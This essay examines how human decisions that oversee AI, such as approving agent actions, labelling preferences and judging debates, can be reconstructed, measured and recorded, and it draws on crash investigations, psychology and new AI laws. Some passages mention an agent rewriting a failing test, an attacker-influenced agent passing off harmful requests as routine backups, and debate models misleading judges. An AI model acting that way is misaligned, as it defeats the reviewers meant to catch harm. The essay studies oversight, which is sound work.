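# Replaying and auditing the human decisions used to oversee AI

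## What it means to replay a human decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch, judge or correct an AI system to prevent or limit harm. In practice it consists largely of single decisions. A person might compare two answers, approve an action by an agent (an AI system that acts on its own, such as by sending files or running code), or read a suspicious transcript and close the case. Companies and regulators rely on these decisions as a safeguard, and eventually someone has to show that they were good. Engineers can often check a program by resetting it and running it again, but they can't reset a person, so they need other evidence of whether a human decision was good.

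In this invented example, AI agents send a review desk 20,000 proposed actions each month, and its reviewers approve 97% of them. One agent asks to copy a table of customer records to an outside storage account and gives "backup" as the reason. A reviewer approves the request. The account turns out to belong to a stranger, and the records leak. An investigator asks whether the reviewer did their job.

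The leak alone does not show whether the reviewer was careless. The screen may have shown only the word "backup" and a file size, in which case a careful reviewer might have approved too. Or the account owner's name may have been clearly visible, and the reviewer may have been approving requests every four seconds since lunch. The investigator would like to replay the afternoon to find out, which is a fairly reasonable hope for the agent's part of it.

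### Replay in software

A program gives the same output again if it gets the same code, inputs, starting state and random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices). *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) describes the method behind rr, an open-source debugging tool. The engineers draw a boundary around the computation and record every input that crosses it and every unpredictable event inside it, mainly the results the operating system returns to the program and the timing of interruptions. Then they run the program again and feed the recordings back in. If the recording missed nothing, the second run passes through the same states as the original. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) list "black box" forensic analysis of failures among the uses of record and replay, which is close to what the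 investigator wants.

AI models are harder to replay than most programs. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. An operator can set it to always pick the most likely word instead, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of models accessed over the internet still vary under this setting. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause: servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests, and a different batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes the dependence on the batch and accepts a seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

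An organisation that runs its own model can accept that trade-off, but a customer who rents one usually doesn't have the choice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls running such a system again "a new experiment, not a reproduction", and *Pollard* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own tests on hosted models.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) defines four grades of replay for workflows that stop for human approval. "Playback" displays the stored trace without executing anything. "Tool-Stub" runs the steps again but substitutes recorded answers for outside services. "Retrieval-Stub" does the same but fetches documents again, and "Live Re-run" does everything anew. *Proof of Execution* (2026) states that even a perfect replay shows only that a run is consistent with the recorded context, not that the outside world still resembles the one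 in which the run took place.

### Three senses of replay for a person

When applied to a human reviewer's decision, "replay" can mean reconstruction, repeat judgment or simulation. People tend to switch between these meanings, although each is used to answer a different question.

Reconstruction means working out from records what happened in a past decision. It relies mainly on the decision record, which stores what the reviewer saw and decided, who the reviewer was, when the decision happened and what authority the reviewer had. From a good record, the investigator could learn whether the owner's name was on the screen, how long the request stayed open and whether the reviewer had the power to refuse it, but not what the reviewer noticed or thought.

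One crash investigation gives an idea of how fully a human overseer's actions can be reconstructed. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to oversee the system. She told investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's control tablet moments before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records from content providers showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and video from a camera facing her showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before it.

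The records were plainly better evidence than her own account on those points, but worse on what she could have seen. The NTSB warned that the forward-facing camera was unlikely to show exactly what the operator might have seen, and its investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appeared on the video.

Repeat judgment is a fresh decision on an already decided case, by the same person or another. It is the human counterpart of Live Re-run. The investigator could show the storage request, on the same screen, to five other reviewers without telling them how it ended. If all five approve, the screen or the instructions become a more likely cause of the approval than the original reviewer. If all five refuse, the approval looks like a lapse. Both results show how people judge the case now, so they are only indirect evidence of how the original reviewer judged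 it.

A replayed decision must also concern the same case, which takes some care to define. For code review, *Guarded Commits* treats two requests as matching only if they have the same repository, policy version, proposed change (in a standard form), and test and analysis results that the reviewer is supposed to inspect.

Police in Tempe also ran something close to a repeat judgment. Four days after the crash, under the same lighting, one officer stood near the median in dark clothes with a bicycle while another drove the same car toward the spot. The driver could see the figure when the car was still 637 feet from the point of impact, but was going 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. The exercise showed that a driver could see someone there, but not how soon an unwarned driver going 45 mph would have noticed them.

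Simulation means using a model to predict what a particular person would decide. The investigator might fit a model to the reviewer's past decisions, then vary whether the owner's name is displayed and whether the request comes at the start or end of the shift. The investigator could test hundreds of such variants, more than any reviewer would sit through. A prediction of "approve" would suggest that the approval was typical of the reviewer, but it would not show what happened that afternoon. Nor would it show that approving was right, because an accurate model of a careless reviewer will reproduce the carelessness.

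The Tempe investigation used simulation only for a machine. Volvo modelled how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them, though the model assumed ideal sensors. Volvo could run this simulation because it had designed the braking system and knew its rules, but nobody has a comparable specification for how a human reviewer makes decisions.

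### Where human judgment enters AI oversight

People oversee AI in settings other than the approval desk. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the "human in the loop" as someone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data, and they add that agents now ask users for approval while working. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that the person's role may be anything from setting the goal to investigating the incident afterwards, so the phrase does not name a safeguard that is either on or off. Five kinds of decision matter most here, and "reviewer" means anyone who makes one of them.

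- Preference labels. A labeller reads two answers to a question about stopping a blood-pressure drug and marks one as better. Developers use many such labels to train a model.
- Judging a debate. Two models argue over whether a piece of code contains a security hole, and a person who could not have found the hole alone decides which of them is right.
- Approving an agent's action. The storage request is an example. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly.
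- Reading flagged transcripts. An automated monitor marks a session in which a coding agent rewrote a failing test. A person decides whether the agent was cheating or the test really was wrong.
- Reviewing AI-assisted decisions about people. A radiologist sees that an AI tool has found no bleeding on a head scan and decides whether to overrule it.

A bad approval lets one action through, while a bad label helps train a model that will answer many people. The two mistakes also differ in how soon anyone can discover them. The leaked table was discovered because a stranger had it, but a labeller who prefers the more confident of two wrong answers may never learn of the mistake.

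### Consistency and correctness

Several of the methods above measure agreement between judgments, which can be of two kinds. Repeatability is how often the same person decides the same case the same way, and reproducibility is how often different people do. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) use the terms this way in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They gave 72 fingerprint examiners comparisons the examiners had already made about seven months earlier, without telling them that these were repeats. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their definite conclusions.

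A judgment is valid if it measures what its users need it to measure. Judgments can be repeatable and reproducible without being valid. A reviewer who approves everything is perfectly repeatable, and two such reviewers are perfectly reproducible, but their reviews are useless.

A reviewer who approves everything can even look accurate. Suppose that 200 of the month's 20,000 actions are harmful (another invented figure). A reviewer who approved them all would be right about the other 19,800, or 99% of the time, but would have a catch rate (the share of faulty items that a reviewer stops) of zero. At a 97% approval rate, the desk as a whole refuses 600 actions. Those 600 might include all 200 harmful ones or none, and the approval rate would be the same.

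Reviewers make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same, as when a reviewer refuses a request at ten o'clock and approves an identical one at four. Systematic error leans the same way each time. Averaging reviewers' judgments reduces noise but not systematic error. Suppose each reviewer independently has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving a request. A majority vote of three is then wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote of five about 6%. But if the screen hides the owner's name from every reviewer, all five will probably approve the request wrongly, and so would fifty. A high agreement score doesn't rule out systematic error, because reviewers who share a blind spot also agree.

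### Five claims behind "a human reviewed it"

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what effective oversight is. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently. Its effectiveness depends on the overseer's epistemic access (the ability to find out what matters), causal power (the ability to change what happens), self-control and fitting intentions.

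*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework paper that came out of the meeting, expands on this. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people and layers of an organisation. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Preference labelling doesn't quite fit this description, since much of it happens before anyone uses the system, though the paper does count retraining as an intervention.

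Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard applies to an arrangement over many cases. A single leak therefore doesn't prove the desk ineffective, and this reviewer could have looked at nothing during a month without leaks. The investigator needs more specific claims, and the parts of the definition help to separate five: that a person was present, could intervene, judged independently, judged consistently and judged correctly.

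An overseer's presence is the easiest thing to document, since a login and a timestamp are enough, but it is the weakest evidence of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues state that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and the Tempe crash supports this. The operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward, but the NTSB found no evidence that the company had examined any video of her before the crash.

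Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm. A reviewer who cannot see who owns the storage account lacks the understanding, even if the screen offers the necessary controls. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the reviewer has no control over that action, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification. The Tempe operator is a mixed case. The car did not alert her when it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, but she would have had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds.

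A reviewer who had the facts and the power may still have adopted the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias (accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong), anchoring on an answer seen before forming one's own, and "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to a stream of requests. Deferring to a colleague causes the same problem. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) describes a case in its 2016 report on forensic science. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint to the wrong man, and a second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, simply confirmed it. The second judgment therefore added little evidence to the first.

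Consistency is in one way the easiest claim to test, because it takes only repeated cases and a way to count agreement. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so the test can't show whether the decisions were correct.

To call a judgment correct, an auditor needs a reference judgment to compare it with. At the desk, that reference could be based on what happened or on what the screen displayed. Approving the storage request was wrong by the first standard but may have been right by the second. An investigator who wants to know whether the reviewer did the job should mostly use the second standard, while the owner of the desk, who wants fewer leaks, also has to consider the first.

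Ordinary work does not supply the answers either. PCAST treats an expert's judgment as a "black box" in the examiner's head, whose accuracy can be measured only by giving the examiner many problems with known answers. It cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The same calculation would give the review desk, which handles 240,000 actions a year and knows of one leak, an error rate of one in 240,000. That rate is correct only if every other bad approval would have come to light by now.

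## Why a human judgment cannot be rerun like a program

Replaying a program requires its starting state and recorded inputs, and nobody can restore either for a human reviewer. An investigator can work around some of the obstacles to replaying a person's judgment, but not others.

### The reviewer has changed

Suppose the investigator shows the storage request again to the reviewer who approved it. The reviewer was perhaps tired and bored that afternoon, and is now rested and nervous. The investigator could imitate the original conditions by scheduling the repeat for the same hour, after the same number of other requests. But nobody measured how tired the reviewer was the first time, so nobody can tell how closely the conditions match.

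Memory causes more trouble, because making the first decision helped change the reviewer. A reviewer who recognises the request might approve it again to look consistent, or refuse it because they have since heard about the leak. If the investigator waits a few months, the reviewer may forget the request, but they still won't judge it as they would have originally, because they will have handled thousands of others and learned from them.

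Engineers can also run two identical copies of a program, giving one the storage request with the owner's name and the other the same request without it. Any difference in the output comes from the name. A single reviewer can only see the two versions one after the other, and seeing the first will affect the response to the second.

### Nobody recorded the whole context

Engineers record a program's inputs at a boundary, but it's hard to say where that boundary is for a person. A perfect recording of a reviewer's screen would miss a colleague's remark at lunch that the agent had been reliable all week, as well as what the reviewer believed the decision was for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier findings that labellers often adjust their answers when they think the answers will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgment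 to teach it a norm. Two labellers could therefore see identical screens and answer differently because only one knew the labels were for training.

Even a number that a person considers irrelevant can affect a judgment. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of asking some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their estimates can differ by as much as half the gap between the two numbers, or about $35,000. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them. Similarly, a reviewer who has just seen a request to copy ten million records may consider a request to copy 40,000 small. The earlier request is then part of the decision's context, but an investigator can't count on the reviewer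 to mention it.

### Skill that people cannot spell out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit" for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and gradually identified the cues. Some had not appeared in published research, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and based a training programme on them.

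Tacit knowledge can therefore sometimes be uncovered, but in the nurses' case it took a research project. If the hospital had only asked them to write their reasons on a form, they might have written little more than "looks unwell".

Experts may also decide without comparing options, which is the step a form is most likely to ask about. In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually came up with only one course of action, rather than narrowing their choice to two under time pressure as the team had expected. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, adjusts it if something would go wrong, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if no adjustment works.

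An engineer can often find the line where a program compared two options and took one. A recognition-primed decision may contain no such comparison, and a commander who is later asked on a form which alternatives they rejected may make some up. Rerunning the decision would also require the remembered patterns behind it. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

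A fast approval is hard to interpret. A reviewer who approves a backup request in four seconds may have recognised a type of request they have seen hundreds of times, or may not have read it.

### Preferences that people form while answering

The problems discussed so far involve recovering a judgment the person had already formed, but on some questions the person may not have had a settled judgment.

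In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot of about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average value of $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one.

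Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) contradicted their own choice in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, by asking for more money to give up the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to win, then adjust it downward by too little to account for the poor odds. A choice between two bets has no such obvious starting point, and the odds of winning or the possible losses count for more.

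They also checked whether careless answers could explain the result. Suppose each student prefers one bet in a pair but sometimes misreports this when choosing or pricing. Let *p* be the probability that the true preference is for the safe bet. To fit the data from the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The closest the model can get is *p* = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

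Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three. The student had also priced each bet three times, at 400 points every time for the safe bet and at 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. The student ranked the safe bet higher in every choice but lower in every pricing, so repeating either question alone would not have revealed the contradiction.

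Lichtenstein and Slovic found the reversals again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reports that two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

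If the wording of the question and the form of the answer help produce a judgment, then a repeat that changes either one doesn't repeat the same judgment. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found a similar problem in feedback on AI answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and direct comparisons between pairs of the same answers. The two methods disagreed about which answer was better in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where only one method produced a tie, so the rate of outright reversals is lower.

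In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the preference labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They distinguish genuine preferences, constructed preferences, and answers that labellers give without any preference because the task requires one. For the third category, they cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues people's answers to the same question months apart were close to random. They accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but worry more about questions of values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

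The approval desk is probably less exposed to this problem, because some of its questions are factual. Whether a stranger owns the storage account doesn't depend on how the question is presented. But how much risk to accept for the sake of a backup is closer to a preference. A reviewer might well approve one request and refuse another with an approve-or-refuse button, then give the approved request the worse risk score.

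### When intuition deserves trust

If experts can't always explain a judgment and nobody can rerun it, an organisation needs some other reason to rely on it. Klein, who had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Kahneman, who had spent much of his studying its errors, looked for such a reason together. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what is going on or what will happen next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, since a building about to collapse probably shows early signs and the crew soon finds out whether they read them correctly. Picking individual stocks does not, because a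 stock's price would already reflect any public information that predicted its future performance.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident in each new case. Kahneman and Klein add that skill is usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be expert at some tasks but not at others that look similar. For instance, auditors may be good with figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

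**Approving agent actions.** Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply fairly well to reviewing AI agents' actions, although they did not write about AI agents. The reviewer's environment is partly regular. A transfer to an account outside the company or the deletion of a folder that has no backup is usually a sensible warning sign. Other cues may not last. A new version of the agent may phrase its requests differently, and an agent under an attacker's influence could make a harmful request look routine just by using the word "backup".

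Feedback is the weaker point, because a reviewer who refuses a request rarely learns whether it would have done harm, and one who approves a request usually hears nothing, whether the action was harmless or did damage nobody has noticed. In the earlier invented example of 200 harmful actions a month, ten reviewers sharing the work equally would each see about 240 harmful requests a year, while the desk as a whole learns of one leak. That experience could teach reviewers that approving is safe. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which experience misleads people. Their example is a physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, and spread the disease with unwashed hands.

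Reviewers get quick feedback on some kinds of request. If an approved code change breaks the software, they hear about it within minutes. So the same person may deserve trust on code changes but not on data transfers, and their years of experience are a poor guide to which kinds of request they judge well. When the cues are clearest, reviewers may not need intuition at all. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms beat people when cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and also when cues are so reliable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. Checking that a data transfer's destination belongs to the company is an example of the second case. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise such algorithms, but warn that people become more passive when an algorithm is in charge.

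**Judging long AI-written arguments.** A debate judge who reads thirty pages arguing that some code is safe meets both conditions less well. When a person writes a fluent and detailed argument, it is at least weak evidence that they know the subject, because such arguments take effort to write. A language model can write fluently for either side, so fluency and detail lose most of their value as evidence. If developers then train models on the judges' verdicts, they reward whatever persuades judges, including errors the judges miss, and fluent, detailed arguments could come to mislead them. Length probably makes this worse. Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, and that evidence which is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make them too confident.

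Judges also seldom find out whether they were right. An organisation can give them more feedback by training them on questions with known answers, and in some subjects that feedback is excellent. In mathematics, for example, a judge who accepts a faulty step in a proof can learn of the mistake immediately from a proof checker. It is uncertain whether skill gained this way carries over to arguments that nobody can check. Fractionated expertise, in which a person is skilled at some tasks in a field but not others, is a reason to doubt it.

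Meeting both conditions shows only that a person could have become skilled. Someone still has to test a particular reviewer to learn whether they did become skilled.

### Algorithms can be rerun and people can be questioned

In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) make a strong case that algorithms are, in some respects, easier to hold to account than people. They argue that discrimination is hard to detect when people make the decisions, while the builders of an algorithm must be far more specific than human decision-making usually allows. This specificity lets an examiner change one input, such as an applicant's sex, run the decision again and see whether the result changes. If a program had approved the storage request, the investigator could add the owner's name and see within seconds whether the decision changed.

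Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, agrees that algorithms permit exact tests of this kind. A loan applicant with a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 could find out exactly which changes would have been enough to reach it. But Stewart also points out that lawyers can question and cross-examine a person, whereas "algorithms produce no testimony", so someone who can't test an algorithm has no way to probe its reasoning.

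Kleinberg and colleagues are right that changing an input is a powerful way to examine an algorithm, provided the examiner has access to the same system. Stewart cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a COMPAS risk score that the defendant could not verify, even though the software was in principle easy to rerun. With a language model, the developer may also have replaced the model since the decision, and even an unchanged model may give a different answer when rerun.

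Stewart is right that questioning can produce evidence that no log contains. A reviewer might explain that the list of approved accounts had been out of date for weeks and that everyone had stopped consulting it. The investigator can then check the list. The interviews with the nurses likewise gave the researchers something to confirm elsewhere. An answer is less useful when nobody can check it, since people can be mistaken or dishonest about their own reasons. The contrast is also weaker for language models than for scores, because a language model will answer questions about its decision, though its answers need at least as much checking.

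### Measurement without replay

An organisation can still measure human judgment despite these obstacles. Exact replay would show what a particular reviewer would have done on a particular occasion if one detail had been different. Most measurements instead estimate how often decisions go wrong, or how much a change affects them on average. These estimates require many comparable decisions, but they don't require restoring any reviewer to their original state. Similarly, a drug trial can estimate how much a drug helps on average, even though no doctor can treat a patient, restore the patient to the day before and try a placebo.

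*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of discrimination that applies equally to people and algorithms. It is based on whether decisions favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. Stewart's paper also depends on human judgments that nobody can replay. Stewart read and classified 168 legal cases, then classified 50 of them again two weeks later. Between 88% and 96% of the classifications stayed the same, depending on the question.

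The investigator could do something similar with the storage request. Suppose 40 reviewers who haven't heard of the leak each see the request once, and 20 of them, chosen at random, also see the owner's name. If 17 of those 20 refuse the request and only 5 of the other 20 do, then showing the name raises refusals by about 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 25. That would be a good reason to change the screen, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether the original reviewer would have noticed the name that afternoon.

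## Recording what the reviewer saw and did

An investigator can reconstruct a past decision only from what somebody stored at the time. Companies usually decide what to store when they build the software, long before anyone asks about a particular case, and increasingly with regulators in mind.

### What the law expects a company to show

The European Union's AI Act deals with oversight records mainly in Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses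 the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

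Article 12 mostly concerns the machine. It sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist), and requires only those logs to identify the people who checked a match. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues more generally that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty without helping anyone show that effective oversight was possible.

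The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, so that a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision significantly affects someone, Article 22C entitles that person to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it. The article does not list the records that would prove a human was meaningfully involved.

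California's more specific rules take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they count a person as involved only if that person understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it along with any other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

In the UK and California, a company that can show human involvement avoids duties that would otherwise apply to it. This gives it a reason to claim involvement on weak evidence, such as a login and a timestamp. Colorado's law creates a similar incentive, which the state's Attorney General has tried to address directly.

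### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It regulates an automated tool only if the tool "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company whose recruiters look at an AI score before deciding could say the score made no difference, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

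The rules the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 place the burden of proof on the company. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that the tool influenced the decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews that output before or during the decision. So a recruiter only has to see the score for the presumption to apply.

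A company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence Staney quotes includes an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output, and enough time, authority and subject expertise to do it. Evidence that the company made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

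Staney reports that the adopted rules were not yet final as of 3 December. A court order had also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

The wording changed before adoption. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft to 11 August, and an interim draft followed on 6 October. In the interim draft, the presumption applied when the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this test in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argued that the test confused correlation with causation, since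 it would also apply when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, does not mention whether the output and outcome agree.

Crenshaw is right that agreement with a score does not show that the score caused the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was independent of the score either. Only the company could have kept a record that would settle this, which is a fair reason to make the company produce one.

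A separate part of the Colorado law gives people who receive an adverse decision an opportunity for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override. This omits the requirements to consider primary evidence and not default to the output, which are probably the hardest to document.

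The law also requires companies to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. Its examples, which are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, all concern the software. A company that kept only these records would have no evidence that a recruiter looked beyond the score. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed during the rulemaking, proposed keeping records of what human reviewers considered.

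Most of the invented review desk's work would fall outside these laws, because copying a table is not a decision about anyone's job or loan. An agent's request to reject 40 job applicants would fall under them. The desk could reasonably use one format to record both kinds of request, and Colorado's rebuttal evidence is a good guide to what to include.

### A decision record for the review desk

The table gives an example of what the desk could have stored about the storage request. Every entry is invented.

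| Field | Entry for the storage request | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Screen content | Image of the screen: the word "backup", a file size, and a closed "Details" panel containing the account owner's name | Whether the reviewer could have found out who owned the account |
| Versions | Version numbers of the agent's model, its instructions, the screen layout, the approval policy and the list of approved accounts | Which software and rules applied that day |
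| Options | Approve or refuse; no way to ask the agent a question | Whether a doubtful reviewer had anywhere to go |
| Authority | Reviewer 14 could refuse any data transfer, from 3 March onward | Whether this person had the power to stop the action |
| Time available | Request appeared at 14:02:07; the agent would wait 30 minutes; 46 other requests had the same deadline | How rushed the reviewer was |
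| Action | "Details" not opened; approved at 14:02:11 | What the reviewer did before deciding |
| Execution | Copying started at 14:02:12 and could not be undone | When the last chance to intervene passed |
| Later changes | Nine days later: account found to belong to a stranger | What people learned afterwards |

The screen entry should be an image, or something equally exact. Review software usually builds a screen from a database and a template, so a screen rebuilt later from stored data may differ from the one the reviewer saw. If the designers moved the owner's name to the top of the screen after the leak, the rebuilt version will show the name prominently, and the investigator will blame the reviewer for missing something that was hidden. At 300 kilobytes each, 20,000 images a month take up only 6 gigabytes. For material longer than one screen, the record also needs to include which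 parts the reviewer scrolled to.

Version numbers help only if the old versions still exist. A record that names policy version 12 is of little use if its link now opens version 15.

The record should list the options the reviewer had, because they affect what an approval can mean. A reviewer with doubts and no "ask" button might approve because refusing seemed excessive. The record should also state what the software does if nobody responds. If it approves requests automatically after 30 minutes, investigators and anyone calculating an approval rate need to be able to tell those approvals from the ones a person made.

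It is easy to record in a database that a reviewer had permission to refuse, but harder to record whether the reviewer was free to use it. For example, a reviewer may have a working refuse button but a manager who complains whenever anyone uses it. Records of what happened after earlier refusals, such as how often a manager reversed them, would help to show whether reviewers could refuse in practice.

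Information learned after the decision belongs in new entries that leave the original unchanged. Otherwise an investigator will see "account belongs to a stranger" next to the approval and may find it hard to remember that the reviewer didn't have that information. The desk might also store the reviewer's written reasons, though their value as evidence is a separate question.

Even a full record of this decision would not explain why the owner's name was in a closed panel, because someone chose that layout months earlier. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, address this problem with an idea from administrative law, in which courts examine how a public body made a decision. They treat automated decision-making as a long process, from commissioning a system and building its model to using it and investigating it afterwards. They call a system reviewable if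 the organisation keeps suitable technical and organisational records throughout. They want these records to be selective, because the people holding the organisation to account need information that is relevant to them and that they can understand.

For the desk, this would mean keeping records of the decisions about the screen's layout, the number of reviewers, their training and the 30-minute limit. If a dozen bad approvals all involved the closed panel, the person to interview is probably whoever signed off on the layout.

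### When a record can answer a question

Collecting more data does not always help. According to Janssen, a record can answer a yes-or-no question about specific events if some procedure could take the record as input and return the correct answer in every case within the question's scope. No such procedure exists if a sequence of events where the answer is yes and another where it is no would leave identical records.

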